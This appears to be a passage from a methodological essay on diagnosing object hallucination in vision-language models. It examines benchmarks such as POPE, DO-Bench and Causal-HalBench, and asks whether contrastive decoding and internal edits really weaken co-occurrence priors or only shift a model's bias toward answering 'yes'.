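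A no-image baseline works better when the question itself creates the expectation. In an example from *NoLan*, LLaVA-1.5 answers "seven" whether or not it is given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. Questions about a single object rarely create such a strong expectation.

The tester can supply the missing context by describing the scene in words: "A photograph shows a dining table, a cup, a person and perhaps other things. Is there also a chair?" The phrase "perhaps other things" is essential. When an earlier study gave LLaVA's language model a complete list of objects, the model only had to check whether the chair was on it. No published study seems to have used an incomplete list to measure expectations, but the analysis would be simple. For each absent object $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the log-odds of "yes" given the list, $f_i$ the logarithm of the object's overall frequency, and $v_i$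 an object detector's highest score for it anywhere in the picture. The tester then fits

$$\ln\frac{P_i(\text{yes}\mid\text{image})}{P_i(\text{no}\mid\text{image})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ell_i+\beta_2 f_i+\beta_3 v_i$$

A positive $\beta_1$ means that the language model's expectations predict the full model's errors, even among objects that are equally common and have equally convincing lookalikes. Repeating the analysis with another model's expectations would also help. If Qwen's list answers predict LLaVA's errors as well as LLaVA's own do, both sets of answers may only reflect something about the questions that affects every model, such as how hard the objects are to see. If LLaVA's own answers predict its errors better, that would be evidence for a language prior, but not proof, since LLaVA's encoder may have learned similar associations.

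Removing the image can also change the task in unintended ways. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier findings that models often answer questions about an image confidently when they haven't received one. Lan and colleagues offered seven models an "unknown" option. Without an image, six never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. A confident "yes" may therefore reflect a tendency to answer as though there were an image. Comparing the log-odds for different objects is safer than interpreting any single answer.

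### Testing in stages

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, use text to rule out other reasons for an error before they blame a language prior. One of their generated pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model has to pass four tests:

1. *Knowledge*: shown an ordinary picture, it judges by common sense that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
2. *Perception*: shown the altered picture, it agrees that the statue is there and denies that there is an umbrella.
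3. *Commonsense bias*: it also reads that the statue holds a sword, and has to go by the text.
4. *Language prior*: it sees the altered picture without the text, and has to say that the statue holds a sword and not a torch.

Each test pairs a true statement with a false one, and the model must judge both correctly, so always giving the same answer fails. The final score counts only the cases in which the model passed the earlier tests:

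$$S_{\text{LP}}=\frac{\text{cases that pass all four tests}}{\text{cases that pass the first three}}$$

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B both scored about 21% on the last test when it included every case, but after filtering, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. GPT-4o scored 89.8%. LLaVA passed only 41% of the commonsense-bias tests it reached, so it often rejected an odd fact even when the fact was given in text. Without those tests, many of these errors would have looked like a failure to use the image.

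The perception test is too easy, however. A model can recognise the statue and rule out an umbrella without being able to tell a sword from a torch. A close-up of the hand would be a better check. VLind-Bench is also about facts such as what the statue holds, so its scores don't measure expectations about which objects appear together. (As a substitute for removing the image, Lee and colleagues tried a plain-coloured picture and a picture of the text. Neither worked, and some commercial models returned error messages.)

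### Matching the positives

A test that asks about an absent cup in one kitchen should also ask about a visible cup in another. A model that applies the word "cup" too loosely or readily accepts cups in kitchens is more likely to say "yes" to both questions, so the hit rate shows how much of the false-positive rate comes with a general readiness to say "yes". The full design crosses expected and unexpected objects with present and absent ones. A lower threshold for saying "yes" to expected objects should raise both their hits and their false positives.

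Objects that are present but unexpected are hard to find, because few photographs show, for example, a toaster in a street. They should also be similar in size and position to the expected objects. A large toaster in the middle of a street would be a poor match for a small one at the back of a kitchen.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* very closely matches trials with and without visual evidence for an expected object by using each photograph twice. Its benchmark, POPEv2, has 500 images from COCO's 2017 training set. The researchers ask about one object in each image, then cover that object with a black patch and ask the same question again. The class and scene are identical, so only the evidence for the object differs. The table gives the published hit rates, the false-positive rates derived from the published scores, and the resulting sensitivity.

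| Model | Hits, object visible | False positives, object covered | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 51.0% | 1.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 35.8% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 22.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 35.8% | 2.0 |

The larger Qwen2-VL models accepted more of the covered objects. They may have stronger expectations, but they may also be better at inferring what is under the patch. In one photograph, a woman and a girl are looking at a laptop. If a black rectangle covers the laptop, a person might reasonably still say that the picture contains a laptop. POPEv2 counts that answer as a hallucination, although the laptop is hidden rather than absent.

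POPEv2 has no unexpected objects, so it can't show how much of the false-positive rate comes from expectation. The paper's claim that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training is also less secure than it sounds, because the scores in its main table are all for such images.

The paper's evidence that the bias lies in the LM head also comes from the edited images. In the last layer, simple classifiers that used the image part of the model's internal states were still 94.9% accurate, while the model's answers were only 80.8% accurate. However, the classifiers averaged the internal states over many input positions, while the LM head uses only the state at the last position. If the information about the laptop never reached that position, the fault would lie in an earlier layer.

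### Changing the visual evidence

A black patch leaves it unclear whether a model ignores the loss of evidence or infers that the object is still there. Lan and colleagues provide a way to tell. They took POPE's positives and blacked out either the object's exact outline or the whole box around it. In a further version, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

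| Model | Object visible | Outline covered | Box covered | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |

Covering only the outline preserves the object's silhouette, which may be enough to identify a baseball glove. The last two columns give the most useful comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time when a box hid the object, but only 34% when something else replaced it. It apparently treated many of the covered objects as hidden, and changed its answer when the image showed they were absent. LLaVA-1.5's answers changed much less. Tests that use black patches, including POPEv2, therefore probably overstate hallucination, and by different amounts for different models.

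"Yes" rates of 27% to 63% are high given that the object was replaced. Some of those answers may be correct, because replacing one of three chairs in a photograph leaves two others. A person would need to check the edited images for remaining examples of the object before counting the other "yes" answers as errors.

Cropping works in the opposite direction, by making the evidence clearer. For an absent object, the tester could crop to the place where an object detector finds the closest match, such as a jar that looks like a cup. If the model stops reporting a cup, poor vision seems the obvious explanation. But a crop also hides the kitchen, so the expectation may have gone too. Suppose that cropping reduces false positives from 25% to 8%. Two more versions of the image would show why:

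- *Hide the surroundings*, but keep the jar at its original size. If this alone reduces the rate to 8%, the errors depended on the scene.
- *Enlarge the jar* in an inset beside the full photograph. If this alone reduces the rate to 8%, the errors depended on poor visual detail.

If either change is enough, the errors required both a suggestive scene and weak evidence.

### DO-Bench

DO-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, varies both the prompt and the view. It has 124 generated scenes, each with an object that is present but unusual there and a typical object that the researchers have edited out. Each scene has ten conditions, which gives 1,240 questions:

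| Object | View | Prompt | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, unusual | Full scene | Neutral, then three levels of a false claim | 4 |
| Absent, typical | Full scene | Neutral, then three levels of a false claim | 4 |
| Present, unusual | Cluster: the object and its immediate neighbours | Neutral | 1 |
| Present, unusual | Crop: the object alone | Neutral | 1 |

The user makes the false claims. When an object is present, the user says "I suspect there is no" such object in the image, then "I believe", then "I am certain". When an object is absent, the user pushes the model towards "yes".

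Two scores summarise the results. *PerceptionAbility* uses the false-negative rate, the percentage of present objects that the model denies, in the two closer views:

$$\text{PerceptionAbility}=100-\tfrac12\left(\text{FN}_{\text{cluster}}+\text{FN}_{\text{crop}}\right)$$

*PriorRobust* uses the error rates in the full scene, as fractions, at levels 0 to 3 of the false claim. It takes the area under the curve of false negatives for present objects ($A$) and of false positives for absent ones ($B$):

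$$A=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12\text{FN}_0+\text{FN}_1+\text{FN}_2+\tfrac12\text{FN}_3\right)\qquad B=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12\text{FP}_0+\text{FP}_1+\text{FP}_2+\tfrac12\text{FP}_3\right)$$

$$\text{PriorRobust}=100\left(1-\tfrac12(A+B)\right)$$

Higher is better for both. The last three rows show what some simple strategies would score:

| Model or strategy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
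| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Always answer "yes" | 100 | 50 |
| Always answer "no" | 0 | 50 |
| Answer correctly until the user makes a claim, then agree | 100 | 16.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 scores far below a model that always answers "yes", and not much above one that always agrees with the user. This suggests that PriorRobust mainly measures suggestibility. The user's claim contains no information about the scene, and a model could give in to it without having learned to expect chairs near tables. It is also sometimes reasonable to give some weight to a person who says they are certain.

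Results from Zhou and colleagues also suggest that stating an expectation in words has a different effect from strengthening a learned one. They erased objects from photographs, such as a skateboard's wheels, and asked models about them in several ways. Models were right 57.8% of the time on direct questions but 69.3% when the question first mentioned that skateboards typically have four wheels. The researchers had expected the reminder to mislead the models, but suggest that it made them more careful.

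PriorRobust also combines object hallucination, where a model accepts an absent object, with the different error of denying a present one. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only about 2% of the absent objects across the four prompts, so it lost nearly all its points by denying objects that were present. LLaVA-1.5 accepted about 62% of the absent objects. The score also includes errors under the neutral prompt, so a model can lose points without being influenced by the user. The change in each error rate from level 0 to level 3 would better measure the claim's effect.

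A simpler problem is that PerceptionAbility uses closer views of present objects only, so a general tendency to answer "yes" raises the score. This may be why InstructBLIP beats GPT-5.2. Closer views of the places where absent objects used to be would give the missing false-positive rates.

Every present object in DO-Bench is also unusual for its scene and every absent one is typical, so the benchmark can't compare typical with unusual objects among either the present or the absent ones. Adding two questions per scene, one about a typical present object and one about an unusual absent object, would allow both comparisons.

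Within these limits, the design works as intended for present objects. Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of InternVL2.5 with every combination of claim and view. Models denied more objects as the user became more certain and fewer as the view got closer. Closer views helped by roughly the same amount at most levels of certainty, so the user's claims still swayed the models when the evidence was clearer. The same trends appeared in a smaller set based on 50 real photographs, and visible traces of editing didn't predict false positives. The exact scores are less stable, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B's PriorRobust was 61.6, 73.1 and 66.4 with three different sets of wording.

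### Replacing a companion object

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, change the scene instead of the prompt, which is a more direct test of co-occurrence. In one COCO photograph, a person is on skis. The researchers use an image generator to replace the person with a bear, then ask about three kinds of object in the edited picture:

- a *contextual* object that is still there, such as the skis
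- an *absent* object that often appears with the one they removed, such as a snowboard
- the *counterfactual* object they added, here the bear

They ask the first two questions about the original photograph too. If the person made the model expect a snowboard, false positives should fall when the bear takes the person's place. The benchmark has 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 questions. Its main measures are the fall in accuracy on contextual objects and the rise in accuracy on absent ones, which are the same as the fall in hits and the fall in false positives:

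| Model | Hits, original | Hits, edited | False positives, original | False positives, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% | 85.6% | 24.8% | 14.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9% | 86.1% | 27.6% | 20.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8% | 86.6% | 21.9% | 19.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 73.8% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 75.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
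| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 68.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Replacing one object removed about 40% of Kimi-VL's false positives and a quarter of InternVL's. These figures may underestimate the scene's effect, since the snow and skis could still suggest a snowboard. Kimi-VL's hits also fell, and its $d'$ hardly changed (2.0 before, 2.1 after). A co-occurrence prior should produce this pattern, because the model becomes less ready to accept any object that usually appears with a person, whether or not that object is in the image.

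Other explanations are possible. The person may have been holding something that looked like a snowboard, in which case the edit removed a lookalike as well as a companion. The editing could also have damaged the skis, which would lower the hits. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and discarded poor images by hand. Damage could plausibly explain Gemini's results, because its hits fell by 8 points while its false positives stayed about the same. For most of the other models, the change in false positives is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

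A third measure is the share of counterfactual objects that the model misses, which ranges from 6.8% for LLaVA-NeXT to 29.3% for InternVL2.5. Xu and colleagues call these misses hallucinations and suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to misleading associations, citing Qwen2.5-VL, which missed 27.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30% of the contextual objects in the original photographs, so it seems to lean toward answering "no" in general. The test would need to show the same bears in their usual settings to establish that the unusual setting caused the misses.

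Causal-HalBench therefore provides good evidence that associations between objects cause some false positives, at least in Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5. It doesn't show where those associations are stored, because replacing the person changes the input to both the encoder and the language model.

### From answers to an attribution

The table below combines these controls, using invented percentages. It assumes that the tester has checked the labels, matched the absent objects on frequency, used neutral prompts and asked enough questions to make five-point differences reliable. The "unexpected" and "expected" columns give false-positive rates for the original photographs, and the next two columns give the rates for the expected objects after the image is changed. The "list" column records whether the model's own answers to an incomplete list of objects predict its errors better than another model's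 answers do.

| Unexpected | Expected | Expected, companions replaced | Expected, detail enlarged | Hits: unexpected, expected | List | Supported attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 30% | 29% | 97%, 97% | No | General yes bias |
| 5% | 25% | 24% | 7% | 88%, 88% | No | Perceptual failure |
| 5% | 25% | 8% | 24% | 88%, 96% | No | Co-occurrence prior, location unknown |
| 5% | 25% | 8% | 24% | 88%, 96% | Yes | Co-occurrence prior, probably including a language prior |
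| 5% | 25% | 8% | 7% | 88%, 96% | Either | Interaction of prior and weak evidence |
| 5% | 25% | 8% | 24% | 88%, 88% | No | Undetermined: the edit may have removed a lookalike |
| 5% | 25% | 23% | 24% | 88%, 89% | Either | Undetermined: neither change affects the errors |
| 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 88%, 90% | Either | Undetermined: too few errors |

Real results will often fall between these rows, and a model may make different errors for different reasons. If replacing the companions reduces false positives from 25% to 15%, the tester can attribute about ten percentage points to the companions but should leave the cause of the remaining 15 undetermined.

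Kimi-VL's results on Causal-HalBench are close to that case. Its false positives and hits both fell when the companion was replaced, which supports a co-occurrence prior for about ten of its 25 points. Without an enlarged view, we can't tell whether those errors also required weak visual evidence. We also have no reason to call the prior a language prior without a list baseline.

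## Using the splits to test methods that claim to weaken priors

Researchers also use POPE's splits to judge methods for reducing hallucination. Higher accuracy on the adversarial split does not by itself show that a method meant to weaken a model's priors has done so, because accuracy can also rise for other reasons, such as a change in how readily the model answers "yes".

### How contrastive decoding works

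The best-known methods of this kind use *contrastive decoding*. The model processes each question twice, once with the real input and once with a degraded one, such as the photograph under heavy random noise. The degraded input is supposed to leave the model with little besides its priors, so subtracting the resulting scores should remove what the priors contribute. For each possible next word $w$,

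$$s_{\text{CD}}(w)=(1+\alpha)\,s(w\mid\text{real input})-\alpha\,s(w\mid\text{degraded input})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. On a yes/no question, only the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" matters. If these log-odds are $m$ with the real input and $m'$ with the degraded one, contrastive decoding gives $m+\alpha(m-m')$.

Suppose a model asked about an absent chair gives "yes" log-odds of 0.5, and adding noise to the image raises them to 1.5. With $\alpha=1$, the adjusted log-odds are $2\times0.5-1.5=-0.5$, which correctly changes the answer to "no". This only works if the noise makes the model more likely to report the chair. Noise that hides the dining table also removes the reason to expect a chair, so the subtracted scores may not contain the co-occurrence prior at all.

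The main versions differ in how they degrade the input:

- *Visual contrastive decoding* (VCD) adds noise to the image.
- *Instruction contrastive decoding* (ICD) keeps the image but tells the model that it is a confused object detector.
- *Self-introspective decoding* (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that get the least attention in an early layer.
- *Attentional vision calibration* (AvisC) keeps only the parts that get unusually high attention, and blanks out the rest.

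These methods usually include a *plausibility constraint*, which discards any word whose probability given the real input is below some fraction, often a tenth, of the most likely word's. The constraint stops the subtraction from promoting absurd words and isn't directly related to hallucination.

### Gains that a yes bias can match

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, note that the evidence for these methods comes mainly from POPE. The adversarial split seemed especially relevant because its absent objects are the ones a prior would lead a model to expect. Xiao and colleagues report that their method, ACE, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.1% to 84.7% on the adversarial split and from 83.4% to 86.0% on the popular split. The larger gain on the split with more expected objects looks like a sign of a weaker prior.

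Yin and colleagues found that VCD and SID mostly just pushed the model's answers towards "yes". On COCO's random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B normally answers "yes" to 39.2% of questions, although "yes" is correct for half of them. It answered "yes" to 28.2% with VCD's noisy images and 23.6% with SID's reduced ones. Because the degraded inputs made the model lean towards "no", subtracting their scores pushed the final answers towards "yes". For an absent chair, if the log-odds of "yes" are −0.5 normally and −2 under noise, the formula gives +1, which creates a hallucination.

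They then tried two tricks that have nothing to do with priors. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random split, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points and changing the close answers raised it by 2.5. The rates below, calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates, show what happened to LLaVA-1.5-7B on each split:

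| Method | Hits | False positives, random | False positives, popular | False positives, adversarial | Split gap in points | Split gap in $z$ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| VCD | 85% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 13.4 | 0.62 |
| SID | 80% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 11.1 | 0.68 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 78% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 7.7 | 0.68 |
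| Close answers changed to "yes" | 84% | 4.6% | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.9 | 0.71 |

VCD more than doubled the false positives on the adversarial split. It improved accuracy on the random split because it added more hits than false positives. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that VCD and the tricks work in the same way, but the last column is hard to reconcile with a weaker prior. The gap between expected and random objects stayed at about 0.6 to 0.7 $z$ units with every method, as it would if each method had only moved the threshold for saying "yes".

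Yin and colleagues tested three models, and only Qwen-VL became more accurate on COCO's adversarial split with VCD. It gained 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 points from changing the close answers.

### Random answers make a weak baseline

Many of the published gains come from a different comparison, in which the model samples its answer according to its probabilities. In one example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about an absent cell phone. The model would always be right if it chose the more likely answer, but it is wrong 8.8% of the time when it samples. The plausibility constraint removes this error by ruling out "yes", because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%.

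The subtraction can have a similar effect. If the degraded input gave log-odds of zero for every question, contrastive decoding with $\alpha=1$ would double the original log-odds. The chance of a wrong "yes" about the cell phone would fall from 8.8% to 0.9%, even though there would be no prior to subtract.

On the adversarial split built from GQA images, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 75.1% right with plain sampling, 76.4% with VCD and 76.3% with only the plausibility constraint. It got 80.9% with *greedy decoding*, which always gives the more likely answer. VCD's gain over sampling was therefore 1.3 points, compared with 5.8 points for greedy decoding.

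The same issue affects an analysis by Chen and colleagues, who built the CONCOR benchmark. They ran four methods on POPE with sampled answers and pooled the three splits. AvisC raised hits and lowered false positives, which they interpret as genuine improvement. VCD and SID raised both, which they attribute to a shift towards "yes". The $d'$ values computed from their rates support that explanation for VCD, but not fully for SID. The table also includes greedy-decoding results calculated from *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Both studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO images.

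| Method | Hits, sampled | False positives, sampled | $d'$, sampled | Hits, greedy | False positives, greedy | $d'$, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 | 76.8% | 5.8% | 2.30 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 | 83.2% | 13.2% | 2.08 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.33 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 | 80.2% | 8.4% | 2.23 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 | – | – | – |

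With sampled answers, SID raises sensitivity from 2.05 to 2.13, so its gain doesn't come only from a bias toward answering yes. The improvement is small, though, given that a simple 95% margin for the difference between two methods is about 0.1. Comparing the methods' answers question by question would probably narrow that margin. With greedy decoding, SID's sensitivity is lower than the unmodified model's, which suggests that its gain with sampling came mostly from making the answers less random. AvisC has the largest gain with sampling, but neither Bendre and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding.

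Bendre and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction pushes hallucinations towards "no" more strongly than correct answers. They ranked the changes in log-odds among questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered with "yes". The AUC was 52% for VCD (about chance), 64% for ICD and 69% for SID. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes".

They conclude that the adjustment is unrelated to hallucination, which is fair for VCD but too strong for SID, whose score is clearly above chance. But SID's information wasn't useful in practice. Adding 0.84 to the log-odds of every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for SID and 85.5% for the unmodified model. A constant can't respond to the image, so any method that claims to should at least outperform one.

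### CONCOR's margin

CONCOR's multiple-choice questions avoid yes bias because the model has to pick one of five objects. The main version has 2,000 photographs. Chen and colleagues present the options in five orders and count a question as correct if the model answers correctly in at least three. They read the scores before the plausibility constraint can discard any options.

Let $\Delta_w$ be the score of option $w$ with the real input minus its score with the degraded input. Contrastive decoding adds $\alpha\Delta_w$ to each option's original score, so the lead of the present object $g$ over an absent object $h$ changes by $\alpha(\Delta_g-\Delta_h)$. Chen and colleagues call the part in brackets the *Contrastive Grounding Margin*:

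$$\text{CGM}(g,h)=\Delta_g-\Delta_h$$

For a whole question, they average the margin over the wrong options. A positive margin means that the subtraction helps the present object on average. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Questions with a positive margin | Mean margin | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
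| None | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 41.6% | −0.03 | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 93.6% | 0.39 | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 74.7% | 1.28 | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 3.25 | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 | 15 |

The margin helps to explain why a stronger contrast improves some methods and harms others. ICD makes small changes that nearly always favour the present object, so tripling them helps. SID makes larger changes, but a quarter of them go the wrong way. VCD harms the present object on most questions. (The relation isn't exact. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD had a positive margin on 60.8% of questions, yet accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%.)

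A positive margin doesn't show that a method has subtracted a prior, however. Writing $s$ for the scores with the real input and $s'$ for those with the degraded one, and rearranging the definition, gives

$$\text{CGM}(g,h)=[s(g)-s(h)]-[s'(g)-s'(h)]$$

The margin is positive whenever the present object's lead is larger with the real input than with the degraded one. If the degraded input were so uninformative that all five options got the same score, the margin would be positive on every question where the model already scored the present object above the average wrong option. With $\alpha=1$, contrastive decoding would then double the existing leads, which would make sampled answers more accurate without changing which option scores highest.

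AvisC's changes look somewhat like this. On the questions it corrected, it raised the present object's score by 17.4, the strongest wrong option's by 16.2 and the other wrong options' by an average of 14.5. A method aimed at the prior should have narrowed the gap between the strongest wrong option and the other wrong options, at least when the strongest was an expected object, but AvisC widened it. CONCOR's baseline also samples its answers, so a control that uses greedy decoding without contrast is still missing.

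The improvement also did not carry over to longer answers. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote full descriptions for the AMBER benchmark, AvisC raised the share containing a hallucination from 46.4% to 48.0%, while SID reduced it to 39.0%. Chen and colleagues trace part of AvisC's problem to wording earlier in the description, which made later hallucinations more likely.

### Results by type of wrong option

If a method weakens a co-occurrence prior, it should help more when the wrong options are expected objects than when they are random. Chen and colleagues' appendix reports accuracy separately for questions whose wrong options all follow one rule:

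| Wrong options | None | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.6% | 69.9% | 75.1% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| Highest mean co-occurrence | 59.1% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 68.7% | 73.6% |
| Highest maximum co-occurrence | 58.2% | 56.5% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 73.0% |
| Random minus highest maximum | 12.4 points | 13.4 points | 12.1 points | 9.1 points | 13.1 points |

AvisC gained 15.5 points against random options and 14.8 against the options with the highest maximum. Its mean margin was also larger for random options (3.84 against 3.04). It therefore seems to help the present object in general, with no sign that it weakens a co-occurrence prior in particular. Only SID noticeably narrowed the difference, by 3.3 points. However, these results probably come from 200 photographs, since the scores for a mixed set of options match those of a 200-image sample elsewhere in the appendix. With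 so few images, the narrowing could easily be chance.

A more direct test is to check whether the scores from the degraded input favour expected wrong options over unexpected ones, as they should if they represent a prior. The main version of CONCOR puts both kinds of option in the same question, so Chen and colleagues could calculate this from their existing scores, but the published margins combine all the wrong options.

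Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of missing labels. In a sample of 200 photographs, they deleted 10% or 20% of COCO's object labels, either at random or with small objects more likely to be deleted, and rebuilt the questions each time. The ranking of the four methods by mean margin never changed, so missing labels are unlikely to explain AvisC's lead over VCD. But the simulation starts from COCO's own incomplete labels, so label errors could still account for some of the 12-point difference between random and expected options.

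### Edits inside the model

Other methods change the model's internal processing instead of its final scores. Some alter *attention heads*, the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on at each step. Others alter *hidden states*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrastive formula to attention, subtracting the attention pattern for a noisy image from the pattern for the real one. The same doubts apply to these methods, because an edit anywhere in the model can change its threshold for saying "yes".

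In this invented example, three different edits reduce false positives on expected objects by about the same amount:

| | Unexpected, absent | Expected, absent | Unexpected, present | Expected, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5% | 25% | 88% | 96% |
| Stricter threshold for all objects | 2% | 14% | 78% | 91% |
| Clearer visual evidence for all objects | 2% | 14% | 92% | 97% |
| Weaker co-occurrence prior | 5% | 12% | 88% | 89% |

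In $z$ units, the split gap falls from 0.97 to 0.47 for a weaker prior but stays at 0.97 for a stricter threshold or clearer evidence. In percentage points, the gap falls in every case, from 20 to 7 for a weaker prior and from 20 to 12 for a stricter threshold or clearer evidence, so a drop alone wouldn't show which edit was made. The adversarial split alone wouldn't distinguish these edits either.

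The positives provide a further check, because weakening a prior should also reduce hits on expected objects somewhat while leaving hits on unexpected objects unchanged. If an edit narrows the gap in $z$ units without reducing hits on expected objects, it may instead have improved the model's vision, for instance its ability to tell jars from cups.

Real edits will often also change the model's general threshold for saying that an object is present. A researcher can correct for this by adding a constant to the edited model's log-odds, chosen on separate photographs so that the model recognises the same share of unexpected present objects as it did before the edit. If the edit weakens the prior, the remaining change in false positives should be larger for expected objects than for random ones.

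*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why it matters to separate better vision from a weaker prior. The researchers pasted the same objects at different places in an image and found that a LLaVA-style model recognised them more often near the bottom. A model trained with the image patches in reverse order did better near the top. They concluded that patches far from the question in the input sequence have too little influence, and rearranged the positions to bring those patches closer. The new model was 4.24 points more accurate on POPE than the best earlier method they compared, although the change wasn't aimed at any prior.

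ACE, the method from Xiao and colleagues, edits both hidden states and final scores. It pastes an out-of-place object into the background, treats image features that hardly change as reliable, and mixes these into the model's middle layers. At the end, it subtracts scores from the altered image and adds scores from the stable features. Its results by split look impressive, but the hit rates implied by the published accuracy and F1 scores don't fit POPE's design:

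| Model | Hits, popular | Hits, adversarial | False positives, popular | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 84% | 21% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with ACE | 82% | 73% | 10% | 4% |
| InstructBLIP | 62% | 83% | 1% | 33% |

The splits share their positives, so each model's two hit rates should be nearly equal, but InstructBLIP's differ by 21 points even without ACE. The large fall in LLaVA-1.5's adversarial false positives may be real, but we can't safely interpret it until someone explains the hit rates. Publishing hits and false positives for each split would make such problems obvious.

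An edit also needs to be compared with an equally large edit that is not expected to affect the prior. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) does this well. It changes 32 selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, both through training and while the model writes captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37% to 23%. With the same training applied to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the model did no better than the matched baseline, so the choice of heads mattered.

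But the captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects, 70% instead of 78%. The edited model may simply have left out lower-confidence objects. The study doesn't separate expected from unexpected objects, so it can't show whether the selected heads carry a co-occurrence prior.

The initial choice of heads can be misleading too. The study first ranked heads by how much their attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, then tested the shortlisted heads by disabling them. *HaloProbe* (2026) finds that the difference in image attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappears after controlling for whether the caption has already mentioned the object. A head could therefore rank highly because it responds to repetition, so the disabling tests are essential.

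Classifiers trained on hidden states need similar care. Bendre and colleagues report that a simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5's twelfth layer predicted which absent objects the model would hallucinate, with an AUC of 97%. Every "yes" about an absent object is a hallucination, so the classifier may only have detected that the model was about to say "yes". Pooling the splits creates another problem for classifiers that predict whether an object is present. Each positive question appears three times, so the same question can be in both the training and test data unless all its copies stay together.

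Changing the question format can reveal that an edit mainly affects yes bias. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) removes what it calls redundant "system attention" in the model's late layers. The edit improved results by only 1.01% on questions with options A and B, and the paper concludes that the mechanism is specific to yes bias. An edit that weakened a co-occurrence prior should also help when the model must choose between an expected but absent object and an unexpected but present one.

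Replacing companion objects would test these methods without relying on how the positives are sorted. If swapping a person for a bear reduces reports of an absent snowboard by ten points before the model is edited and by two points afterwards, the model's answers depend less on the companion than they did. The researcher would still need to check that the edited model recognises real snowboards in unexpected places. A successful edit wouldn't show where the prior originated, and neither would retraining the encoder or the language model.
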